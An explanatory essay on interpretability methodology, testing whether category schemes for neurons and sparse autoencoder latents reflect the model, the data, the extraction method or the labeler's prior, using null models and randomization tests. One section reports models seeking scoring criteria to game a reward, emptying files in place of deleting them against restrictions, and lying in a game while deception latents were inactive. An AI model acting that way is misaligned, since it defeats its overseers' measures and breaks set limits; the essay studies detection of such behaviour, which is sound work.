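# Testing whether categories of neural network units come from the model or from the labeler

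## What it means for a category of units to be discovered or imposed

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks work internally. Much of this work involves picking out parts of a network, finding the inputs that activate each part, and naming it. A large language model has far too many parts to study one by one, so researchers sort them into types such as "syntax neurons" or "reasoning features". A category scheme is a list of these types and the rule for assigning parts to them. A good scheme reflects distinctions that the network acquired in training, but a scheme can look just as orderly when it instead reflects the texts researchers ran through the network, the tool they used to divide it into parts, or their own expectations.

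Suppose researchers pick one unit in a language model, find the twenty passages on which it is most active, and ask a second language model to describe them briefly. The passages come from contracts, statutes and terms of service. The second model returns "legal text", and the researchers catalogue the unit as a legal feature. But legal drafting is also full of semicolons, and a unit that responded only to semicolons could have produced the same twenty passages, so rereading them won't show which kind of unit it is.

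### Units, latents and the labeling pipeline

Anthropic's post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a language model as turning words into long lists of numbers and then producing words again. These numbers are called activations. A unit is any part of the network that has one activation value per input, such as a neuron (a single entry in one of the lists) or a direction (a weighted sum of many entries).

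Neurons are often hard to name, even though they seem like the natural units to name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own weighted combination of neurons. This can work because most features are absent from most inputs, so only a few combinations are active at a time.

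A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant offset, d_i is the i-th direction in the dictionary, and f_i(x) is the strength with which that direction is present. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing x and penalizes it for large values of f_i(x), which pushes most of them to zero. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and f_i(x) is its activation value, so a latent is also a unit. The supposed legal feature is a latent. Bricken and colleagues worked on a layer of 512 neurons, and the dictionary they studied most closely had 4,096 latents.

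An SAE puts out numbers. The names come from a labeling pipeline, which has four steps:

1. Researchers choose the units: every neuron in a layer, a random sample of latents, or only the latents whose activity differs most between two sets of texts.
2. They run a collection of texts through the network and keep examples of where each unit is active, often only the strongest.
3. A labeler, which may be a person or a language model, reads the examples and writes a description. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of such methods, give "legal clauses" as a sample result.
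4. The labeler, or a second one, assigns the described units to categories.

Any of these steps can affect the outcome. Feldhus and Kopf report that descriptions are highly sensitive to the prompt and to the language model that writes them. Bricken and colleagues warn that keeping only the strongest examples makes many neurons with several unrelated meanings appear to have only one. Even for their well-supported Arabic script latent, Arabic script made up 98 percent of the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which the latent's activation exceeded 5, but only 25 percent of those on which it was barely active.

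Some recent pipelines do not use a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to turn a list of activations into text and another to turn the text back into the list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release tests, describes one use of this method. A Claude-based investigator read the texts alongside records of the model's behavior, Claude clustered the findings into patterns such as "awareness of wrongdoing", and people reviewed the clusters. Each text describes a whole list of activations rather than a single unit, but a person or model still has to write and sort the descriptions, so the doubt about the legal feature applies here too.

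### Four sources of a category

A category in the finished scheme can come from what the model learned in training, from structure already in the input data, from structure created by the architecture or the extraction method, or from the labeler prior, which is what the labeler expects units to mean before it sees the evidence about a given unit. Classifying categories as either discovered or imposed is therefore too coarse, because a category that comes from the data reflects real structure that the model did not learn.

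Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE is trained only on a layer's activations, not on what the rest of the network does with them. If a latent's effect on the output still fits its description, that fit is evidence about the model that the data alone cannot supply. When they set the Arabic latent to zero, for example, the network's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. A latent could be active on exactly the right passages and still fail this check, because correlations in the texts persist through the early layers whether or not the later layers use them.

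How far such correlations survive is easy to underestimate. Contracts resemble one another in vocabulary and punctuation before any network processes them, and an untrained network, one that still has its initial random weights, will generally give similar inputs similar activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, put the point in a toy model. Let z be a list of underlying features, most of them close to zero on any given input, and let a matrix D squeeze them into a shorter list of numbers, x = Dz plus a little noise. Now multiply by a weight matrix W that nobody has trained:

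$$Wx = (WD)z + W \cdot \text{noise}$$

The result has the same form as the input, with the same features in z mixed by a different matrix. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues squeezed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed them through a small random network with a nonlinear step. The three features still appeared as separate arms in the output.

A labeler that finds "legal text" in an untrained network may be describing a real pattern. The random weights may have preserved a difference in the input between contracts and other writing, and the label may predict very well where the unit is active. It would still be wrong to say that the model learned to recognize contracts, because its weights were never trained. Heap and colleagues found that language models often describe units from random and trained networks about equally well. That result is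 hard to interpret without distinguishing what activates a unit from what the model learned.

A network's architecture can also add structure. In another toy experiment, Heap and colleagues fed a random network Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread as their structured data. An SAE could represent the structured data much more sparsely than the noise before they passed through the network, but only slightly more sparsely afterward. This suggests that the network's architecture makes outputs sparse almost regardless of the input. Heap and colleagues leave open whether structure inherited from the data or structure added by the network matters more in full-size transformers.

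The extraction method can shape the result even more, since an SAE returns a sparse list of directions for whatever activations it receives. Changing only the dictionary size changes which latents it returns. When Bricken and colleagues increased the number of latents from 512 to 4,096, the number devoted to base64, a way of writing binary data as text, rose from one to three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had still more. A finding that the model has three kinds of base64 feature therefore depends at least partly on the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, held parts of the SAE at random values, and the latents appeared almost as interpretable as those of a fully trained SAE.

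An SAE may also prefer one sort of content to another. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical argument that the demand for sparsity favors cues. A cue is a surface property, such as a word, that tends to occur together with the concept a category names. Researchers often look for "reasoning" latents by comparing answers that work through a problem with answers that state the result, and the longer answers also contain more words like "wait" and "but". Ma and colleagues write the activations for a reasoning passage as

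$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where v_1 is the direction of the cue, a is its strength, and g is random variation over k − 1 other directions, scaled by b. The variation stands for the many ways of wording and ordering the same reasoning. They then look for the code that minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute values in the code. All the directions are at right angles, so each one can be treated separately, and the solution is simple: subtract λ/2 from the size of every coordinate and set anything smaller than that to zero. The cue sits in one coordinate and survives if a is larger than λ/2. The variation has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1) in each coordinate, and the more directions it covers, the less of it clears the threshold.

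To illustrate the imbalance, suppose a and b both equal 1, λ is 0.5, and the variation covers 100 directions. The cue and the variation then start out equally large overall. The cue keeps 0.75 of its strength, but the other coordinates have a typical size of 0.1, and on average only about one in a hundred exceeds the threshold of 0.25. Ma and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected squared length of what survives from the variation shrinks exponentially in (k − 1)λ².

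The proof assumes a perfect dictionary and leaves out how an SAE learns one. Ma and colleagues offer it as a motive for experiments, not as a description of real SAEs. Within those limits, it is directly relevant to the legal latent. Legal content varies across documents such as leases and statutes, but the semicolon is the same in all of them. If a network represents both legal content and semicolons, an SAE trained on it could learn a semicolon latent whose strongest examples are all contracts. "Legal text" would then be the wrong name for that latent, even though the network had learned something about law.

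### The labeler prior in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how a labeler can read its evidence correctly and end up with the wrong name. For two competing descriptions it takes this form:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{legal text})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{semicolons})}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the latent responds to semicolons. The labeler has seen many more features with names like "legal text" than with names like "semicolons", so it starts with odds of 30 to 1 for the legal description. The top passages it is then shown are all legal and full of semicolons. If the latent responded to legal text, the passages would certainly be legal but might well have fewer semicolons, so the likelihood of this evidence is 0.5. If it responded to semicolons, the top passages would probably look like these, because contracts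 use semicolons most heavily in this collection, so the likelihood is 0.9. The odds for the legal description become 30 × 0.5/0.9, or about 17 to 1.

The labeler still settles on "legal text" with some confidence, although the evidence counted against it by nearly two to one. A labeler with even prior odds would have leaned towards semicolons after the same passages, so different priors are one way two language models could come to describe the same unit differently. Another twenty contracts would not help much. Six independent pieces of evidence of this strength would be enough to overturn the prior, but more passages from the top of the same range are far from independent, because the same overlap between law and semicolons produced them all.

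The labeler can learn much more from inputs for which the two descriptions make different predictions than from the contracts. Suppose the latent is also active on passages that have semicolons but no legal content, say from novels and computer code. The likelihood of that outcome is 0.01 if the latent responds to legal text and 0.9 if it responds to semicolons, so the 17 to 1 odds for "legal text" fall by a factor of 90, leaving odds of about 5 to 1 in favor of semicolons. If the latent is inactive on those passages instead, the likelihoods are 0.99 and 0.1, and the odds for "legal text" rise to about 165 to 1.

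A strong prior can be justified. If 30 in 31 latents with such a history did respond to legal text, the labeler would be right to start there. The prior is a problem when it reflects which topics people write about, or which names appear in earlier catalogues, and has no connection with the network being studied. A fixed list of categories can make this worse. If the list has an entry for law but none for punctuation, the prior odds of law over punctuation are in effect infinite, and no passage from any novel can change them.

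### Safety claims that rest on names

The legal latent is harmless, but researchers use the same kind of name to judge whether a model is deceiving them. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed concepts in advance, including deception, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and distress, and used contrasting pairs of texts to find SAE latents that matched. It then searched the model's training records for episodes in which those latents were unusually active. One search found an episode in which the model looked through a file system for the criteria that would decide its score, while a "strategic manipulation" latent was active. A rough name may be good enough for finding behavior like this for a reviewer to examine. But Anthropic also had to discard clusters of episodes in which a latent was active because the model was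 only reading about the concept or writing fiction that involved it. The latents evidently respond to deception as a subject, as well as to something that occurs when a model deceives.

Conversely, a model can lie while its "deception" latents are inactive. In preliminary work with small samples, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (*The Secret Agenda*, 2025) found that latents automatically labeled as related to deception were rarely active when models lied about their role in a game.

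Anthropic's inferences sometimes go well beyond picking out episodes for review. In another case, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do so, and emptied them instead. A latent named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered this. Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it internally represents as morally wrong. The latent's activity is a measurement that holds whatever the latent is called, but it shows that the model represented its action as wrong only if the latent responds to wrongdoing and not, for instance, to the vocabulary of apology. Anthropic published the latent's top passages and its effects on the output alongside the claim, and tested some other latents in the same document by changing their activity and observing the model's behavior.

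## Writing the category scheme as a claim that can fail

A name such as "reasoning features" bundles several assertions together, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on another. An invented example makes them easier to tell apart. Researchers draw 1,000 latents at random from an SAE trained on a language model's activations. A second language model describes each latent and sorts it into one of five categories:

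| Category (invented example) | What its members respond to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One word or piece of a word | 40% |
| Syntax | A grammatical property | 20% |
| Topic | A subject, such as law or cooking | 25% |
| Reasoning | A step of inference | 5% |
| Unclassified | No rule fits | 10% |

The researchers conclude that about 5 percent of the SAE's latents are reasoning features, after finding 50 in their sample. Sampling error is a minor concern, since the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. What they mean by "reasoning features" matters far more.

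### Five claims in one name

They could mean any of the following, in rough order of strength.

1. The descriptions predict activation. Someone who has only a latent's description can tell which unseen passages will activate it. The claim fails if a description borrowed from another latent predicts just as well.
2. The latents track the concept and not a cue. A reasoning latent should be active on an argument that contains no "therefore" or "wait", and inactive on a recipe that contains both. The reverse pattern would refute the claim. Ma and colleagues judged one candidate "lexical rather than functional" because it was just as active on descriptions of objects, data layouts and artwork that used the same technical vocabulary.
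3. The category depends on training. The researchers run the same pipeline on a null model, a version of the system in which they have destroyed the claimed structure and kept the rest. If 5 percent of its latents also come out as reasoning features, the claim fails.
4. The members form a separate kind. Reasoning latents should resemble one another more than they resemble topic latents, on some measure that played no part in the labeling. The claim fails if the two groups shade into each other without a gap, or if a second SAE trained on the same activations yields different groups.
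5. The members play the role in the model that their name describes. Suppressing the 50 reasoning latents should harm the model's reasoning more than suppressing 50 equally active latents from other categories. If the harm is the same, or falls equally on every kind of text, the claim fails.

A stronger claim about a category can hold even when a weaker one fails. Fifty latents could form a tight cluster with a real effect on the output and still have the wrong description. A category that comes from the input, and so also appears in a network with random weights, could pass every test of prediction but fail the comparison with a null model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore grades evidence separately for each type of claim. For a description, it counts selected activating examples as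 weak evidence and correct predictions on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence comes from testing hard negatives, which resemble the concept but lack it, and from showing that the description does not fit similar features equally well. For a role in the model, even an intervention with the predicted effect is only moderate evidence, because the model may have other pathways to the same behavior and because replacing activations with an SAE's imperfect copy introduces errors of its own.

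### When the wording outruns the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tried to measure how often researchers word a weak claim as a stronger one. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models and graded each claim twice on a three-level scale, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording asserts. The lowest level is association, as when a classifier can read sentiment off a layer's activations. The middle level is intervention, where changing the activations changes the output. The highest level is counterfactual, where the output on a particular input would have been different if the activation had been different. A claim has a gap if its wording is graded higher than its method. Claude Opus 4.5 made the initial annotations under human oversight, using a written codebook and five worked examples.

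Of the 185 scored claims, 53.5 percent had a gap, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 44 to 63 percent. Most gaps were one rung wide. Typically, an experiment replaced some activations and changed the output, and the paper described this as finding "the circuit" for a task. Gaps of two rungs occurred in 12.4 percent of the scored claims, as when a paper took a classifier's success to mean "the model encodes X". Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

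The result depends heavily on how the codebook ranks a few verbs. It places "encodes" on the top rung, although many researchers use the word to mean only that a classifier can recover the information. In the same paper, Joshi and colleagues give other researchers a checklist that places "X encodes Y" on the bottom rung. When they recoded the claims whose gap rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0 percent.

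Seven language models then graded all 186 claims from the same codebook. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They had set a threshold of 0.6 beforehand. Agreement was 0.66 on what the methods could establish and 0.56 on what the wording asserted. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34 percent of the claims and Mistral Large in 66 percent. Opus 4.5 found one in 42 percent with a single fixed prompt, well below the rate in its initial annotations. Joshi and colleagues treat the agreement only as a check on consistency, since the models were trained on much of the same literature, and they warn against reading the gap rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

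The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but category names have the same problem as the verbs. A description that predicts activation, however accurately, is evidence only of association, yet "reasoning feature" suggests to most readers that the model reasons with it. Researchers who mean only association can avoid the ambiguity by stating which of the five claims they are making.

### Universal Neurons

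In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) based their category scheme on much firmer evidence than names chosen by reading examples. They asked whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights end up with the same neurons, and expected recurring neurons to be more likely to have a clear meaning. They ran 100 million tokens of text through five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random seeds, and computed the correlation between the activations of every neuron in one model and every neuron in each of the others.

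Each copy has 98,304 neurons, so the best match for a neuron may look good even if no other neuron does the same job. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline. They multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which replaces the neurons with arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and looked for the best match among the mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron i is the difference, averaged over the other copies:

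$$\text{excess correlation} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\,(r_m - b_m)$$

Here m indexes the four other copies, r_m is neuron i's highest correlation with any neuron in copy m, and b_m is its highest correlation with any mixture of that copy's neurons. A high value means that the other copies contain neurons that match neuron i much better than arbitrary directions do.

Of the 98,304 neurons, 1,253, a little over 1 percent, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, a model from another family, and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues called these neurons universal but noted that there was "no principled threshold" for the term. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied a close variant of the measure to five GPT-2 small models at three points in training. At the last point, 11.3 percent of neurons passed a cut-off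 of 0.4, 5.7 percent passed 0.5 and 2.4 percent passed 0.6. The share roughly halved with each step, with no sign of a natural gap between universal neurons and the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues next inspected many of the universal neurons by hand and, from what they saw, wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test marks every token yes or no, for instance according to whether it contains a digit or is a plural. The score is the share of the neuron's variance that disappears once the answer is known:

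$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is the test's answer (1 for yes) and β is the fraction of tokens marked yes. A neuron whose activation is 1 on every "an" and 0 elsewhere scores 1 on the test for "an". If it were also active on a second, equally common word, it would score about 0.5.

The most common family was unigram neurons, which respond to one word or piece of a word. Alphabet neurons, a subclass, respond to single letters and to tokens that begin with them, and 18 of the 26 letters had at least one. Other families responded to position in the text, to syntax, or to meaning. The first previous-token neuron found was active after commas. Gurnee and colleagues then reran the unigram tests with the labels shifted by one token and found many more. Neurons that responded to meaning were much harder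 to test automatically, and many interpretable neurons remained uncategorized.

Unlike schemes made by inspection alone, this one has tests that anyone can run on another neuron to get a number. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that visual inspection invites cherry-picking and can act as a Rorschach test, in which researchers see what they already believe. They asked for concrete null and alternative outcomes. Inspection alone provides neither, because a researcher can create a new family for a neuron that fits none of the existing ones, or leave it out.

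### What selection does to the claim

Gurnee and colleagues selected neurons for recurrence, whether or not anyone could interpret them, which is better than picking the interpretable ones. But the families still describe only the selected neurons. If, hypothetically, half of the 1,253 universal neurons were unigram neurons, then unigram neurons could make up anything from 0.6 to 99.4 percent of the whole model, depending on how many of the 97,051 neurons below the cut-off were also unigram neurons.

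The selected neurons are also unusual. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are mostly inactive and occasionally very active, while the activations of other neurons tend to follow a bell curve. A cut-off that favors sharply selective neurons probably favors unigram neurons too. The study supports the claim that neurons that recur across seeds often have clear interpretations, but not the claim that GPT-2's neurons come in these families or in any particular proportions.

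Recurrence also doesn't establish what a family does. Nandan and colleagues found that setting universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than setting other neurons to zero. This is evidence that universal neurons matter as a group, but it doesn't show whether syntax neurons handle syntax. Gurnee and colleagues ran a test that could have refuted the name of another type, "entropy neurons", which they had identified from the neurons' weights. They fixed one such neuron at higher values and compared its effects with those of 20 random neurons. The model became less certain about the next token, while the ranking of the candidates stayed largely the same.

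### Fixing the scheme in advance

The simplest remedy for selection is to sample at random. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, compares 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen neurons, so its finding that the latents are more interpretable applies to the average latent and not just to attractive examples. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 latents uniformly from each SAE. They counted a latent as high-level if at least six of ten strongly activating contexts, all from different held-out documents, shared a stable concept. A latent did not count as high-level if a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain the contexts. The denominator included every sampled latent, even those with no usable explanation.

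In a standard SAE, 17.2 percent of latents passed, compared with 34.8 percent in an SAE trained on activations averaged over longer passages. Both SAEs worked on the same layer of the same model, so neither percentage describes the model alone. The 5 percent in the invented example would not either, even with perfect sampling and labeling.

A scheme for that example might give the labeler 20 passages per latent and apply these rules in order, stopping at the first that fits:

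1. Single-token: one token accounts for at least 80 percent of the latent's total activation.
2. Syntax: at least 16 passages share a grammatical property, in different words.
3. Topic: at least 16 passages share a subject.
4. Reasoning: at least 16 passages contain a step of inference where the latent is active.
5. Unclassified: everything else.

The order of the rules affects the shares. If the reasoning rule came before the topic rule, latents active on worked mathematics could move from topic to reasoning. Published schemes can have the same problem. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts latents that are active unusually often into six classes. Position latents respond to a token's place in the text, alphabet latents promote words with a given initial, and PCA latents lie along the directions in which activations vary most. The first definition concerns inputs, the second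 outputs and the third geometry, so one latent could meet more than one.

The unclassified option matters just as much. Without it, the labeler would have to assign the 100 leftover latents to other categories, and if half of them went to reasoning, that category would double in size.

The threshold of 16 passages needs a reason too. Suppose a generous labeler would find a step of inference in 60 percent of passages picked at random. The probability that a latent with 20 unrelated passages passes the reasoning rule is then

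$$\sum_{k=16}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{20-k} \approx 0.051$$

A thousand such latents would yield about 51 "reasoning features", as many as the researchers found. Requiring 18 passages would reduce the number to about four.

Researchers who want to vouch for individual latents need a stricter standard, because each of the 1,000 tests could produce a false positive. A common choice is the Holm correction, which ranks the tests by p-value, the probability of a result at least that strong if only chance were at work. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,000, the next with 0.05/999, and so on, and stops at the first failure. This keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 5 percent. Under the generous labeler, only a latent with inference in all 20 passages would meet the first threshold of 0.00005, so the researchers would need more passages or a narrower definition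 of inference. If they care only about the category's share, they can tolerate some false members and compare the total with the number expected by chance.

Some researchers derive the threshold from a null distribution. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) does this for neurons in a model of tabular data, testing whether each one is significantly selective for a single concept. With 100 million tokens, however, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the rule also needs a minimum effect size.

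The researchers should write these rules while looking at one set of latents, then apply them unchanged to another. Near-duplicates can make the two sets less independent. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text, and a random split would put some of them in each set. Universal neurons from another seed would not be an independent test either, because they qualify as universal by resembling the ones already seen.

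Researchers can also record their analysis decisions in advance. Before extending a pilot from 40 neurons to 400, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of auto-interpretability scores, fixed the wording of three possible outcomes and ruled out exclusions and any later choice of scoring rubric. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) wrote down nine predictions about how a model represents Python, each with the result that would refute it, and recorded a cryptographic hash of the analysis plan, which changes if anyone edits the file. For each of 169 constructs, such as the for loop, Wilam identified the 5 percent of neurons that responded most and expected this set to stop changing at some point in training.

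The rule for detecting that point was faulty. It dated twelve constructs to the same checkpoint only because the checkpoints being compared were closer together near the end of training. Wilam corrected the rule, logged the changes, and found that none of the 169 sets had settled. Wilam had revised the rule after seeing the data, and therefore tested it by inserting artificial settling points. The new rule detected over 99 percent of the abrupt ones but none of the gradual ones placed at 1 trillion tokens or later, so the data rule out only some kinds of settling.

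A scheme that lists "for-loop neurons" should name the checkpoint, because the list may be wrong for the same model later in training. Wilam found that only 14 percent of the neurons in the sets measured at 84 billion tokens still belonged to the sets at the end of training, at 2 trillion tokens. Removing the current sets clearly hurt the model's predictions at the relevant points in the code, but Wilam could not distinguish the effect of removing the old sets from that of removing random neurons. Nandan and colleagues, by contrast, found that over 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. However, they followed a small group selected for its consistency, while Wilam followed the 7,373 neurons most responsive to each construct.

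## Choosing what to randomize

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest in each of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which a scan divides its subject. The difference was significant at p < 0.001 in 16 voxels, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity.

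With that many tests, about eight voxels should pass by chance, and neighboring voxels tend to pass together because their signals are correlated. When Bennett and colleagues applied two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25. *Go Figure*, a paper on brain images, says people often cite the study as proof that brain scanning is unreliable, when its only message was to correct for multiple tests. A longer paper by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, with the same title as the study, points out that the correction doesn't prevent other errors. For example, researchers may pick voxels because they correlate strongly with a task and then report the strength of that correlation as a finding.

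*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" as a general term for a result that researchers get by running a complete analysis on a system that they know lacks the relevant mechanism. The paper's demonstration uses BERT, an early transformer language model, with random weights. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and split each layer's averages into principal components, the directions in which they vary most. Some components correlated (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

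A multiple-testing correction should remove the correlations, which are individually weak. It would not remove the probe's success, because random weights preserve differences between inputs, and the probe can predict sentiment from those differences. Inferring that the network computes sentiment is still a mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, and recommends comparing the result with the same analysis of a randomized network. In a larger experiment with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

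A category's share, such as the 5 percent for reasoning latents in the invented example, can mislead in the same way as the probe, so it needs the same comparison.

### What each null model keeps

Researchers can randomize the network, its inputs, the directions they study or the labels. Several of the options below involve the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer.

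| Null model | Keeps | Destroys | What a difference from it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Architecture, input texts, initial weights | Everything training changed, including the scale of the weights | Training matters, though perhaps only through the scale of the weights |
| Re-randomized network | Architecture, input texts, mean and variance of each weight matrix | The learned pattern within each matrix | The learned pattern matters, and not just its scale |
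| Random weights with trained embeddings | The learned embedding of each token | Whatever the later layers learned | The later layers add something to the embeddings |
| Noise in place of embeddings | The trained weights of the later layers | Any fixed link between a token and its embedding | The result depends on the text |
| Rotated activations | All the information in a layer, including distances and angles | Alignment with individual neurons | Neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons |
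| Random directions | The trained network and its activations | The extraction method's choice of directions | The method finds better directions than chance |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The initial weights and the training so far | Later training | The category changed after that point |
| Shuffled labels | The units, their activations and the size of each category | The match between a unit and its label | Labels fit their own units better than they fit others |

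To test whether a category depends on training, a re-randomized network is usually a fairer comparison than an untrained one, because the untrained network's weights can differ greatly in scale from those of the trained network. Heap and colleagues suggest this difference explains why, on several measures, their re-randomized networks resembled the trained network more closely than the untrained one did.

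Replacing embeddings with noise is more useful for checking the labeling pipeline. Heap and colleagues drew new noise for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated embeddings. If a labeler still found "legal text" latents in such a network, that category would be coming from the labeler, since the network never received the words.

Some of these null models cannot test certain claims. Shuffling the categories among the 1,000 latents would always leave exactly 50 reasoning latents, so it cannot test a claim about the category's share, although it can test whether the labels fit their units. Rotation can test claims about neurons but not about SAE latents, because a new SAE trained on rotated activations can learn the same dictionary, rotated to match, with the same reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. Its latents would then be active on the same passages as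 before.

### Rotated neurons and random directions

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used rotation to test whether naming individual neurons makes sense. Earlier work had found that random mixtures of neurons were as interpretable as single neurons. If that were generally true, researchers could find a nameable concept in almost any direction, and a list of named neurons would reveal nothing special about the neurons.

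Their labeler was a fixed procedure. They used a collection of images in which people had marked where each of more than a thousand concepts appeared, such as lamps, wheels and colors. For each neuron k they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5 percent, and measured how well these regions matched each concept c:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

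Here M_k is the set of pixels that neuron k marks in an image, L_c is the set that people marked as concept c, and the sums run over the images. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues called a neuron a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, and counted how many different concepts had at least one detector.

They applied this to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, which they had trained to classify scenes. They multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix Q, producing 256 new units, each a mixture of all the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation preserved all the information, because the next layer could undo it by multiplying by the transpose of Q, and the network would then classify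 every image exactly as before. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

This is good evidence that the neurons in those layers are special directions. It is weaker evidence about training, because the rotated layer still contains everything the network learned. Snapshots taken during training are better evidence about that. Bau and colleagues found that detectors for objects and parts of objects began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, or slightly more than one pass through the 2.4 million training images.

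In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found that individual entries in the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, were no more interpretable than random directions. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. A catalogue of named entries would therefore have failed the test that AlexNet's neurons passed.

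SAE latents did better. Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 latents per layer with equal numbers of random directions and directions from two older methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. GPT-4 described each unit from a few text fragments that activated it strongly, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the unit's activations on other fragments. Each unit's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. The latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but independent component analysis had caught up by layer 4, and in the final layer the latents had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers, or that the features there may be harder to describe from their inputs.

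Random directions can also be a very weak baseline. Cunningham and colleagues projected the activations onto each one and replaced negative values with zero, which tends to produce a unit that is active on a lot of unrelated text. The random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues, which came close to matching a fully trained SAE, were a stronger baseline because training could still adjust when each latent was active. They also drew random directions in two ways, uniformly or with the same covariance as the activations. Matching the covariance favors directions along which the activations vary more, so these directions should usually be harder to beat. A report that latents "beat random directions" means little unless it specifies how the researchers drew the directions and what they still trained.

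### The randomization test

A single null network shows what can happen without training but not how often. To find that out, researchers need many of them. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a statistic in advance, such as the share of latents in a category, and measure it on the trained network. Call the result T_obs.
2. Make B null networks, each with its own random weights.
3. Run the whole labeling pipeline on each one, including training a new SAE, with the same texts, settings, number of latents and labeler. The labeler should not know which network a latent comes from.
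4. Measure the same statistic on each null network, and count how many values are at least as large as T_obs.
5. Compute the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Here T_b is the value for null network b. If training made no difference to the statistic, the trained network would be another draw from the same distribution as the null networks. With 99 null networks, it would be equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the trained network among the draws.

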